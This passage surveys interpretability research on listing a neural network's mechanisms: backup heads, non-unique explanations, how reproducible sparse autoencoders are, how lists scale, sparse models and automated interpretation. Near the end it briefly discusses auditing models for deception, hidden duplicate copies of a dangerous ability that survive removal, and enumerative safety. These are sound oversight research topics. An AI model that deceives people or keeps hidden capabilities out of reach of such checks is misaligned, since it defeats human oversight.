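The detectors are not interchangeable. In a sentence containing "make it probable", the "it" detector picks out the phrase but the "there" detector misses it. They seem to pass on similar information, since the same four value subcomponents, which help determine what information attention carries forward, are the most likely to matter when either key matters. A fifth tends to accompany only the "there" key. We could list one detector for both kinds of phrase, or two detectors with a shared output. The single entry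 is simpler, but we couldn't tell from it which phrases the model would stop detecting if one key were missing.

VPD also found six subcomponents that are all active at the start of emoticons. Their timing suggests that they belong together, but we can't tell from timing alone whether they are duplicates or do different parts of the job.

### One computation in several heads

Many language models have attention heads that attend mainly to the previous token. In the layer that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, all but one head did this to some degree. Someone counting these heads might conclude that the model has several copies of the same mechanism.

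By VPD's count, the model instead has one mechanism for looking at recent tokens, which operates in several heads at once. A single query subcomponent and a single key subcomponent, both spread across the heads, produce much of this attention. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had relied on it, while removing any other query subcomponent in the layer made no noticeable difference.

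The heads also seem to collect different information from those tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the directions in the residual stream that each head reads from, giving more weight to directions in which real activations vary. The heads overlapped about as much as expected by chance, or slightly less. They overlapped slightly more in where they wrote their results. The differences from chance were small, so the researchers consider this weak evidence that the heads are not redundant. Using several heads may let the model bring forward more information than one head can carry.

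A skill can be even harder to locate than this. In *On the Creation of Narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tried to turn large general models into small specialised ones by removing the parts that a chosen skill didn't need. Skills were often not confined to parts that they could cleanly separate from the rest. In experiments on an artificial task, they also found that some narrow skills depended on simpler ones, and that networks learned these dependent skills much faster when trained on a broad range of skills.

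These results count against treating each quantum as a separate module. If two skills both rely on a third, removing the third damages both, and keeping only the parts that one skill needs also keeps some of the parts that the other needs.

### Removing parts together

Gong and colleagues find backups without testing every pair by starting from a set of parts they already know about. Their method, conditional co-ablation (CoAx), measures the effect of removing each remaining part, both with the known set in place and with it removed. A part's score is the size of its effect without the known set minus the size with it. If A is the known part in our example, removing B has an effect of 0 while A is present and 4 once A is gone, so B scores 4. An irrelevant part scores 0. With 10,000 parts, this takes about 20,000 runs of the model on each input instead of 50 million.

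In the name-copying circuit, CoAx ranked a documented backup above another randomly chosen head 94% of the time. The best method that examined only the intact model did so 67% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, CoAx ranked the backups correctly only 40% of the time, so its success depended on removing the right heads.

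The results were weaker in other tests. Gong and colleagues tested whether the scores predicted how much each head helped to repair other mechanisms. The correlation was positive in 11 of 12 cases but averaged only 0.12. They also looked for missing induction heads in eight other models. The heads that CoAx chose did better than random heads in all eight, but better than the next-strongest induction heads in only five. The successful additions show that these models have more induction heads than a short list would include.

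CoAx needs a known part to start from, and ablating one part at a time won't find one if A and B each compensate when the other is removed. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how much each head directly added to the output, which revealed the name movers even though other heads could compensate for them. This method works less well for a mechanism early in the network that affects the output only through later parts.

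### Merging copies into one entry

Once researchers have found the copies, they still have to decide whether to merge them. Bushnaq and colleagues propose grouping by description length, which would merge the six emoticon subcomponents if they were always important together. In a list of 10,000, each name takes about 13 bits, so replacing six names with one would save about 66 bits each time.

This kind of clustering can group several parts of one computation, but it won't merge a mechanism with its backup. A dormant backup is unimportant whenever the main part is working, so the two are never needed at the same time. Clustering also won't merge exact duplicates if the decomposition marks only one of them as important. To merge parts that can replace each other, researchers would have to compare the parts' effects, including when other parts are missing.

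Gong and colleagues tested a related approach for selecting heads that are active together. It ranked the documented backups almost as well as CoAx did. But when they removed eight heads along with the name movers and measured the change in the logit gap, the approach's eight highest-ranked heads matched the effect of removing the real backups less closely than eight random heads did. Being active together is therefore a useful clue that parts have the same role, but not proof.

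Cross-layer transcoders merge copies in another way, by using only one entry for a feature that several MLP layers build up. This shortens the list and simplifies the attribution graph.

The shorter list leaves out where the computation happens. If A and B were in different MLP layers, a cross-layer transcoder could represent them with one entry that supplies the evidence in both places. Removing that entry from the transcoder would destroy the behaviour, while removing A from the real model would change nothing. The entry would therefore describe the function correctly but give the wrong prediction for what happens when one location fails. Cross-layer transcoders also replace only MLPs, so they can't merge the duplicated attention heads in GPT-2 Small. And because they are trained on the activity of an intact model, they are unlikely to represent a backup that is inactive until something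 breaks.

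## Would two analyses of the same model give the same list?

With current methods, two analyses of the same model usually give different lists. If researchers train a sparse autoencoder twice on the same activations, the two dictionaries can share fewer than half of their entries. Repeated runs of VPD also find different subcomponents. In networks small enough to search completely, thousands of explanations can get perfect scores on standard tests. Researchers disagree about whether the methods are at fault or no single correct list exists.

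Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for each of its parameters. The equation x + y = 10 does not identify x and y, but adding x − y = 2 does, because only x = 6 and y = 4 satisfy both equations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues apply this idea to interpretability. An explanation of a network's behaviour is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the criteria for a good explanation.

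### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then tried the two main strategies for explaining a network.

- **Circuit first.** They searched for parts of the network that compute XOR without the rest, then interpreted the neurons in each part as logic gates such as AND and OR. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.
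- **Algorithm first.** They started from a way of computing XOR, such as "A or B, but not both", and looked for neurons that carry its intermediate results. To test a match, they copied those neurons' activations from a run on one input into a run on another, and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicts. They tried two algorithms, and both fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

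Some explanations counted separately in these totals are very similar. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list four formulas that fit. One amounts to "A or B, but not both" and another to "neither both nor none". These are logically equivalent and fit the same neurons, with 0 and 1 swapped at the intermediate steps, so most people would call them one explanation. Other explanations differ only in location. Two neurons in the first hidden layer can each carry "A or B", so the same formula fits in two places, which is another case of the duplicate parts problem.

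Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the other strategy. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. That gives some hope for language models, which perform many tasks relative to their number of neurons. But in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

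Méloux and colleagues recommend stricter criteria for researchers who want a unique explanation. Preferring the sparsest circuit still left more than one candidate, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They suggest borrowing from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple model correctly describes a more complicated one. An explanation would have to account for all of the network's states and give a causal reason for leaving anything out. They did not test whether these requirements would leave only one explanation.

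### Rival explanations in language models

Nobody can search every circuit in a language model, but in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) searched every subset of some small groups of neurons. The experiment used models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step (Simba in this example).

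Replacing all 12 neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, replacing either of two subsets with no neurons in common had the same effect. Such alternatives were more common when the model was less confident of its original answer, although Yavuz chose the cut-off for confidence after seeing some of the results.

Two analyses can also differ because they study different versions of a task or divide the model into different parts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for variants of the same task can share few connections and work poorly on each other's examples. The model may use several mechanisms for what researchers call one task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of large components were similar across examples, but also across unrelated tasks. Circuits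 made of neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples.

We also cannot assume that rival circuits are interchangeable. Makou and colleagues found that circuits for common and rare tokens mostly worked on each other's inputs. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which studies how reasonable choices of method change the resulting circuit, tested its own circuits for the same pattern and found that they were not interchangeable.

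### Training a dictionary twice

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes two autoencoders trained on one layer of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. Each had a dictionary of about 32,000 entries. They saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose paired off the entries of the two dictionaries to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted an entry as shared if matching by reading direction and matching by writing direction gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

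By this measure, the dictionaries shared 42% of their entries. Dictionaries of about 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even with nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of a dictionary's entries had no match in any other. Many unmatched entries had good descriptions, so a convincing label is not evidence that another run would find the same entry.

The entries that do recur seem to matter most. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2 and found that an entry reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. We can't compare this directly with the 42%, because they compared only writing directions and used a different model and a smaller dictionary. Most entries reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing stable entries damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far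 more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable entries often responded to superficial details such as word fragments.

Taken together, the unstable entries from different runs covered similar regions of the model's activations, so they were not just noise. But each run described the region with different directions. Similarly, two surveyors could map the same land, one measuring distances north and east and the other north-east and north-west. Each would need two directions, but they would have none in common. Two analyses can therefore list the same number of entries without listing the same ones.

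More training data makes the entries more repeatable. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of entries strictly matched the reference after training on 5 million tokens, compared with 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at these smaller amounts, so two dictionaries can reconstruct the model's activations about equally well with very different entries.

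Two analyses that use the same dictionary might still explain the same output differently. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the activations equally accurately while choosing different active entries. The paper also redesigns the autoencoder to make it more repeatable. The version that did best on artificial data chose almost the same entries every time, but it did worst on a Pythia model. With 40 entries active at once on Pythia, two runs of a standard autoencoder had roughly 23 in common, and two runs of the variant that did best on Pythia had about 31.

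### Are dictionary entries basic units?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested completeness by moving entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some entries improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete.

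To test whether entries were atomic, researchers trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a GPT-2 dictionary. It split an entry for Albert Einstein into pieces that included science, famous people, German and words starting with "E". It used about four pieces per entry but captured only 55% of the variation in the directions, so these breakdowns are far from exact.

Leask and colleagues illustrate such combinations with pictures of red, green or blue circles, squares and triangles. A dictionary could have six entries, three for colours and three for shapes, and use two per picture. It could also have nine entries, such as "blue square", and use one per picture. Because training rewards using fewer entries for each picture, a larger dictionary may learn the nine combinations even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

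Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the strongest case that basic units exist. They assume that a model builds every representation from at most K features on a fixed list, that these features can be recovered from their sum, and that every set of K features occurs, with freely varying strengths. They prove that no exact dictionary can use fewer than K entries per input, and that any dictionary with a shorter list must sometimes use at least 2K.

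The nine-entry dictionary does not contradict this theorem, because a single "blue square" entry works only if blueness and squareness always appear in the same proportion. One direction cannot represent both faintly blue and strongly blue squares.

According to the theory, small dictionaries find the most common basic features and larger ones keep them. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 entries had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 entries. Some broad features disappeared in medium-sized dictionaries but returned in large ones. In the example they examined closely, the feature no longer disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use more entries at once. Some feature splitting may therefore result from too strict a limit on active entries.

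These results weaken the claim that dictionaries simply keep dividing as they grow. However, they come from embedding models and concern what a model represents, not how its weights compute those representations.

### Repeating a parameter decomposition

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared runs of VPD with different random seeds. For every direction in one run, they found the most similar direction in another run and averaged the cosine similarities.

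| What they compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| VPD, reading directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, writing directions | 0.48 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD before training, whole subcomponents | 0.01 |
| Single-layer transcoders trained on the model's final output | 0.44 |
| Single-layer transcoders trained to imitate each layer | 0.81 |

The similarity of two whole subcomponents is the product of their reading and writing similarities, so a pair would score 0.28 if both directions matched at about 0.53. This is well above chance but far below what identical parts would score. The comparison also covers only directions, so it does not measure whether two subcomponents with moderately similar directions matter on the same tokens and have the same effect on the output.

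Consistency alone doesn't make a method correct. For example, listing a network's neurons gives the same answer every time, even though neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Bushnaq and colleagues would like different runs of VPD to agree, but they care more about whether the parts it finds describe the network's real computation.

They also doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition. Neural networks may be easy to train because many different solutions work, and the paper suggests that each network may likewise have many equally faithful decompositions. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because even if training could have produced many different good networks, the one it produced might have only one good decomposition.

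### Choosing between explanations

Preferring the shortest description doesn't always break the tie, because which list is shortest can depend on the language used to write it. Suppose each dictionary entry for the coloured shapes takes 1,000 bits to write down, and all nine kinds of picture are equally common.

- **One set of names for all entries.** Naming one of six entries takes log₂(6) ≈ 2.58 bits, so describing a picture by colour and shape takes 5.17 bits. Naming one of nine combinations takes 3.17. The nine-entry list costs 3,000 extra bits but saves 2 bits per picture, so it is shorter for more than 1,500 pictures.
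- **Separate names for colours and shapes.** Naming one of three colours and one of three shapes also takes 3.17 bits, so the six-entry list is always shorter.

Both cases use the same pictures and the same two dictionaries, and only the naming system differs. Analysts also choose the level of detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines interpretations relative to a chosen level of abstraction, so one circuit can have several interpretations, including the circuit itself at the most detailed level.

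Requiring robustness to ablation rules out lookup tables, but several decompositions can still meet the requirement. Suppose a weight matrix passes two numbers through unchanged, and almost every input uses both. One decomposition has a part for each number. Another has one part that reads and writes along (0.6, 0.8) and one along (−0.8, 0.6). Each pair of parts adds up to the original matrix, and removing any part changes the output on almost every input, so the requirement doesn't distinguish between the two decompositions.

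Grouping the two parts into a single mechanism would remove this ambiguity, so a list of mechanisms could be unique even if the list of subcomponents is not. But Bushnaq and colleagues' grouped subcomponents had an average similarity of only 0.32 between models. Imperfect training may explain some of the disagreement, since VPD does not fully satisfy its own robustness rule.

Causal interventions could not single out one match for XOR, because all 159 passed the test perfectly. In language models, which components seem to matter can also depend on the kind of intervention. Yavuz selected 12 neurons in a small Qwen model that seemed to help it answer questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions barely changed the lead.

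The neurons had nearly the same activations on every question. They supplied a constant signal that the model relied on, but showed no sign of carrying information about a particular capital. A researcher who used only the first test might list them as a mechanism for recalling capitals, while one who used the second would not.

### Is there a true list to find?

Peng and colleagues' results support the hope that a true list exists and that better methods will converge on it. The finding that the most repeatable dictionary entries carry most of the signal also supports this hope. The evidence is weaker for mechanisms, because repeated decompositions of the weights agree with each other much less than the best repeated dictionaries do.

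Others think that different lists can be valid for different purposes. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits the task, and Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals, and two different lists could both make that possible.

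Méloux and colleagues connect this view to two ideas in the philosophy of science. Explanatory pluralists hold that the world is too complex for one complete explanation, so several can coexist if they answer different questions or simplify in different ways. Pragmatists such as Bas van Fraassen judge explanations by their use. Pluralism easily allows both a six-entry and a nine-entry list of coloured shapes. It helps less with the XOR network, because Méloux and colleagues kept the question and the method of simplifying fixed and still found conflicting explanations.

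Some of those conflicts might disappear in a fuller explanation. If two neurons can each carry "A or B", an explanation that names both could replace two incomplete ones that each name only one. Other conflicts may remain whatever researchers do. Méloux and colleagues compare such rival explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

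The most pessimistic possibility is that large networks have no clean mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that calling VPD's parts a network's true mechanisms assumes that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. Disagreement between analyses can't show that they don't exist, because analyses would also disagree if the methods were poor or if many different lists were valid. The entries that recur in almost every dictionary suggest that there is some real structure, but part of it may be in the text rather than the network. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work in which dictionaries for transformers with random, untrained weights also had plausible descriptions. Researchers could repeat the comparison between seeds on an untrained copy of the same model to find out how much of the agreement reflects what the model has learned.

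## How does the list grow as models grow?

In 2026, Eric Michaud, who had proposed the quanta hypothesis with colleagues, described a trained network as simulating a much larger, sparser one. In the imagined network, mechanisms are separate and have few connections to each other. The real network has too few neurons to keep them separate, so it stores them in superposition. A list of mechanisms would then be a list of the imagined network's parts, and its growth would depend on how fast the imagined network grows when developers enlarge the real one.

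In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a language model with wide MLP layers that used only a few neurons at a time. They then trained ordinary, narrower layers to imitate the wide ones. Each neuron in the narrower layers mixed about 150 of the original neurons.

### Three ways to grow

One of three possibilities Michaud considered is that larger models might add ever rarer mechanisms, as the quanta hypothesis predicts. Researchers could then reuse their work on smaller models, but they would need more and more text to find examples of each new mechanism.

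Larger models might instead have different mechanisms, but not many more of them. For example, a larger model might use one exact algorithm for subtraction where a smaller one uses dozens of rules of thumb. The list would not get much longer, but researchers would have to start it again for each new model.

It is also possible that growth adds mechanisms that are hard to learn but that the model uses often. Examples of each would then be easy to find, and most of the work would go into understanding them.

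The evidence does not settle which of these happens, and the answer could differ between skills. For example, Gordon and colleagues' results suggest that larger models keep a smaller model's token groups, but do not show that larger models add new ones.

### The cost of rare mechanisms

If mechanism use follows the power law in the quanta hypothesis with α = 0.34, the model uses the k-th mechanism with a frequency proportional to k^-1.34. It uses a mechanism ten times further down the list about 22 times less often (10^1.34), so researchers need about 22 times as much data to collect the same number of examples of it.

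| Position on the list | Inputs per use | Inputs needed for 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37,000 | 3.7 million |
| 10,000 | 810,000 | 81 million |
| 100,000 | 18 million | 1.8 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 390 million | 39 billion |

The factor of 22 depends on α, which is unknown for real mechanisms. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, note that published scaling exponents for language models include 0.07 as well as 0.34. With α = 0.07, the factor is about 12. They also measured how often the entries in two real dictionaries were active. Between the 100th and 10,000th entries, an entry ten times further down the list was active only about four to five times less often. However, dictionary entries may not correspond to the model's own features, because splitting and absorption change how often each entry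 is active.

### What larger dictionaries found

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic extracted millions of features from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's current models. They trained sparse autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries, and checked which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had their own entry. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had one, while rarely mentioned elements did not.

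If a dictionary had N entries in use, a concept that appeared slightly less than once in N tokens had about an even chance of getting its own entry. A dictionary with ten times as many entries in use therefore covered concepts about ten times rarer. By this rule, finding a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take roughly a billion entries in use. The largest dictionary had 34 million entries, of which only about 12 million were in use.

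Some of the growth came from entries splitting. One entry for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. But the larger dictionaries also had entries for earthquakes, which had no counterpart in the smallest. Claude could name every London borough, but even in the largest dictionary the researchers found entries for only about 60% of them. The others may not be entirely missing, since a dictionary can describe a rare concept by combining broader entries, such as one for large cities that aren't capitals and one for places in New York State.

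All three dictionaries described the same model, so the results show how much of one list researchers recover with more effort, not how the list changes from one model to the next. Dictionary size has not risen steadily since then. Gurnee and colleagues used a dictionary with 10 million entries for Claude 3.5 Haiku, while the largest that McDougall and colleagues trained for Gemma 3 had about 1 million.

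### Entries spent on curves

Larger dictionaries could also use too many entries on common curved features and so miss rare ones. Michaud and colleagues worked out when training would favour this.

They treated training as a choice of how many dictionary entries to give each feature. A new entry reduces the average error by the frequency of its feature multiplied by the error it removes when that feature is present. Suppose a curved feature is present on 10% of tokens, and one more entry would reduce its error by 0.001. The average error would fall by 0.0001, the same reduction as from completely capturing a new feature that appears once in 10,000 tokens. Training would therefore add the entry for the curved feature before adding one for any new feature rarer than that.

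If the error on each feature falls as n^-β, where n is the number of entries it receives, the outcome depends on whether β is larger than α. When it is, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary. When β is smaller, the number grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

where N is the size of the dictionary. With α = 0.34 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times larger finds only about six times as many features. In one simulation, the most common feature was curved and all the others were simple. A dictionary with 100 million entries found only 3 million features and used the other 97 million entries on the curve.

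The researchers don't know whether real dictionaries behave this way. The value of 0.05 comes from artificial data spread over the surfaces of spheres with six to eight dimensions. When they let the strength of the feature vary too, which they consider more realistic, additional entries stopped helping after about two per dimension. They looked for entries crowded together in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and found very few. Gurnee and colleagues' dictionary likewise used only ten entries for the line-length curve. An image-recognition network had more near-identical entries, but some may have been duplicates.

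### Finding the smallest circuit

Even with a complete list, researchers would have to work out which entries produce a given behaviour, and this search gets harder as the list grows. In 2025, Adolfi and colleagues proved that many versions of circuit search are intractable in the worst case, even for simple networks made only of MLP layers. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can solve every case of these problems in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size.

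The difficulty of the search depends on what "smallest" means. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates this with a network of six parts that takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The network combines the parts' outputs by XOR, so two identical outputs cancel. One part outputs x₂, two output x₁, two output x₁ XOR x₂, and the last always outputs 0. The network's output is therefore always x₂.

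A researcher might keep three parts, one that outputs x₂ and two that output x₁. The x₂ part alone is enough, so removing both x₁ parts together doesn't change the result. But removing any one of the three parts does, so the circuit looks as small as possible when parts are tested one at a time. Another circuit, made of one x₁ part and one x₁ XOR x₂ part, also gives x₂. Neither of its parts works alone, so it can't be cut down further, even though the x₂ part by itself is a smaller circuit.

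Weaker guarantees need far fewer tests. Suppose the full set of parts reproduces the behaviour and the empty set does not. Removing parts in a fixed order must then break the behaviour at some point. Researchers can find such a point by repeatedly halving the range, but this proves only that one remaining part is essential. The table shows roughly how the number of tests grows.

| What the search guarantees | 10,000 parts | 100,000 parts |
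|---|---|---|
| At least one part is essential | 14 | 17 |
| Every part is essential by itself | up to 100 million | up to 10 billion |
| No smaller circuit exists, by testing every subset | 2^10,000 | 2^100,000 |

The worst-case results rule out a method that is always fast and always right. Researchers who use a fast method therefore need another way to check its answer, and they can't assume that a small circuit it finds is the smallest. But the results don't imply that circuits in trained models are hard to find. Training might produce networks that are much easier to search than the hardest possible ones, and a method can work well in practice without being fast on every network.

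Hadad and colleagues used software that proves facts about neural networks to certify that a circuit matches the full model across a continuous range of inputs, not just on sampled examples. In their tests on standard image models, circuits chosen by sampling could fail after tiny changes to the input. Certifying a circuit takes extra computing, though, and the tests did not include language models.

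### Decomposing only what one task uses

In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) estimate that fully decomposing a frontier model would require scaling up by several orders of magnitude from the 67-million-parameter model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. But researchers may not need the whole list. Vigouroux and Sharkey developed targeted parameter decomposition, which separates only the mechanisms that matter on chosen inputs.

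Running the usual method unchanged on the chosen inputs doesn't work. Those inputs use only some directions in the activations, so the method can give the parts arbitrary weights in every other direction. Removing such a part may damage unrelated behaviour.

Vigouroux and Sharkey train on two streams of text, one with a chosen set of inputs and the other with ordinary text. Each weight matrix gets a catch-all component, defined as the original matrix minus the sum of its separated subcomponents. On the chosen inputs, an adversarial search weakens the catch-all by whatever amount does the most damage, so the subcomponents must reproduce the network's output by themselves. On ordinary text, the catch-all stays at full strength. A penalty on using subcomponents in either stream pushes mechanisms that the chosen inputs don't need into the catch-all.

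In a toy network with 100 mechanisms, the method recovered exactly the three requested, in about 500 training steps instead of 2,500. It also decomposed the part of Bushnaq and colleagues' model that handles CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. This took about 7% of the computing used for the full decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents, compared with 9,972 for the whole model.

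A model containing only those 1,638 subcomponents predicted CSS somewhat like the original, with a KL divergence of about 0.6. On every other language tested, the divergence was at least 2, and on English text the model mostly predicted "the". Many of the subcomponents also matter outside CSS, so removing them all would damage other abilities. Some are surprisingly specific, such as one that matters for indentation in CSS but not in Python.

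The 1,638 subcomponents are not simply a subset of the 9,972. When the researchers targeted two short lines of Python, they found 77 subcomponents, but the full decomposition uses 1,708 on the same lines. If two mechanisms are always active together in the chosen text, the method may merge them into one. Researchers therefore can't build the complete list by decomposing one task after another and adding up the counts.

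The catch-all can also hide duplicate mechanisms, because the penalty favours separating out only one copy. Someone trying to remove a dangerous ability could therefore leave a working copy behind. To look for hidden duplicates, Vigouroux and Sharkey checked whether removing a subcomponent did more damage in the extracted circuit than in the full model, where a duplicate could compensate. They found preliminary evidence that the CSS decomposition was missing some mechanisms.

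Researchers have also used the method on a 12-layer model with about 85 million parameters, not counting those that convert to and from tokens. Targeting two lines of Python gave 248 subcomponents. Targeting makes the work required depend more on the task than on the length of the full list, which would help most if growing a model mainly adds rare mechanisms. But researchers have to choose the inputs, so they may miss mechanisms that matter on inputs they didn't think to include.

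### Training models with few connections

Another option is to train a network that is easier to divide in the first place. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, gradually reducing the number kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

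The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary "dense" models with the same average loss.

The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text. Including connections outside the circuit, these parts have 41, so a researcher could plausibly work out what they do without starting from this task. The parts of a circuit for matching nested brackets have hundreds of connections.

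Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Making a model sparser without changing its total number of weights makes it less capable. A larger model can be more capable and easier to interpret if the number of nonzero weights stays the same, but the researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still described that limit as a challenge.

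Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models to match frontier ones. They suggest using sparse models to study dense ones, by training a sparse model alongside "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's record of a quotation mark from double to single and translated the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to output a single mark. A second test had a weaker effect. To save computing, a bridged model could be limited to a narrow but important task, such as deception.

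Korznikov and colleagues found a more efficient kind of sparsity by limiting the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. In their main model, only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer are active at once. Their results imply that reducing the limit from 64 active neurons to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and that making the layer 2.3 times wider offsets this. In 14 of 15 further examples, circuits of at most 50 neurons reproduced at least 95% of the probability of the model's predicted word, and the median circuit had 12 neurons.

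But this model has only five layers and was trained on simple children's stories, so the trade-off may be worse for harder text. Its circuits also include only MLP neurons, which leaves out how attention moves information.

The sparse model also provides a rare test of whether a dictionary of the right size finds the right parts. Korznikov and colleagues gave a transcoder exactly 8,192 entries, with 8 active at once, to match the layer it was imitating. On average, the closest entry to each neuron's output direction had a cosine similarity of 0.71, compared with 0.47 for a sparse autoencoder. So these methods recover the entries only approximately, even when researchers know the length of the list.

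### Having AI systems do the interpreting

A list of millions of mechanisms would be too long for people to interpret one by one. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, automated this work for single weights. Their system sets a weight to zero and finds the places in a text where the model's predictions change most. A language model, usually Gemini 3 Flash, then writes 100 candidate descriptions of when the weight matters, each as a short program.

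To test a description, the system removes the weight everywhere except where the program marks it as important. Keeping the weight only in those places must recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and keeping it only in the other places must recover no more than 25%. The program also can't mark more than half of the text, which excludes descriptions such as "always".

The table shows the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed. In the last column, a weight passed only if its average score on ten new pieces of text was reliably good.

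| Model | Text used to write the description | One new text | Ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The sparse models were much easier to interpret, but most of their nonzero weights still had no reliable short description. In Pythia, about one weight in eight seemed interpretable on the text used to write the descriptions, but almost none of those descriptions held up reliably on new text. Without strict tests, an automated system could therefore produce a long list of plausible but false entries.

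A description that passes the test also explains only when a weight matters, not what computation it contributes to. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim chose this narrower goal because they could test it automatically. Their system follows a fixed procedure, so their results don't show how well an AI agent would do if it could choose its own experiments.

Automation would help most if larger models have many new mechanisms that are each fairly simple. A model with 50,000 nonzero weights would need 5 million candidate descriptions, which a computer can write and test. Rare mechanisms would still require enormous amounts of text, unless an AI agent could work out what input might activate them and write examples. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models might perform complex tasks in ways that nobody can describe simply. If growth mainly adds mechanisms of this kind, better automation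 would not produce a readable list.

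## What could a list of mechanisms be used for?

The most ambitious use for a list of a model's mechanisms is to check every item and conclude that none is dangerous. No existing list is complete or reliable enough for that. An incomplete list could still help researchers notice when a model reaches an answer in an unusual way, find out what further training changed, or edit a model by hand. Experiments on these smaller uses have had mixed results, and simpler methods that don't need a list have often done as well or better.

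### Checking every item

Tests can show that a model has deceived someone, but not that it never will, because nobody can test every input. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic suggested listing all of a model's features instead, a plan known as enumerative safety. If the list were complete, a claim about every feature on it would also cover untested inputs.

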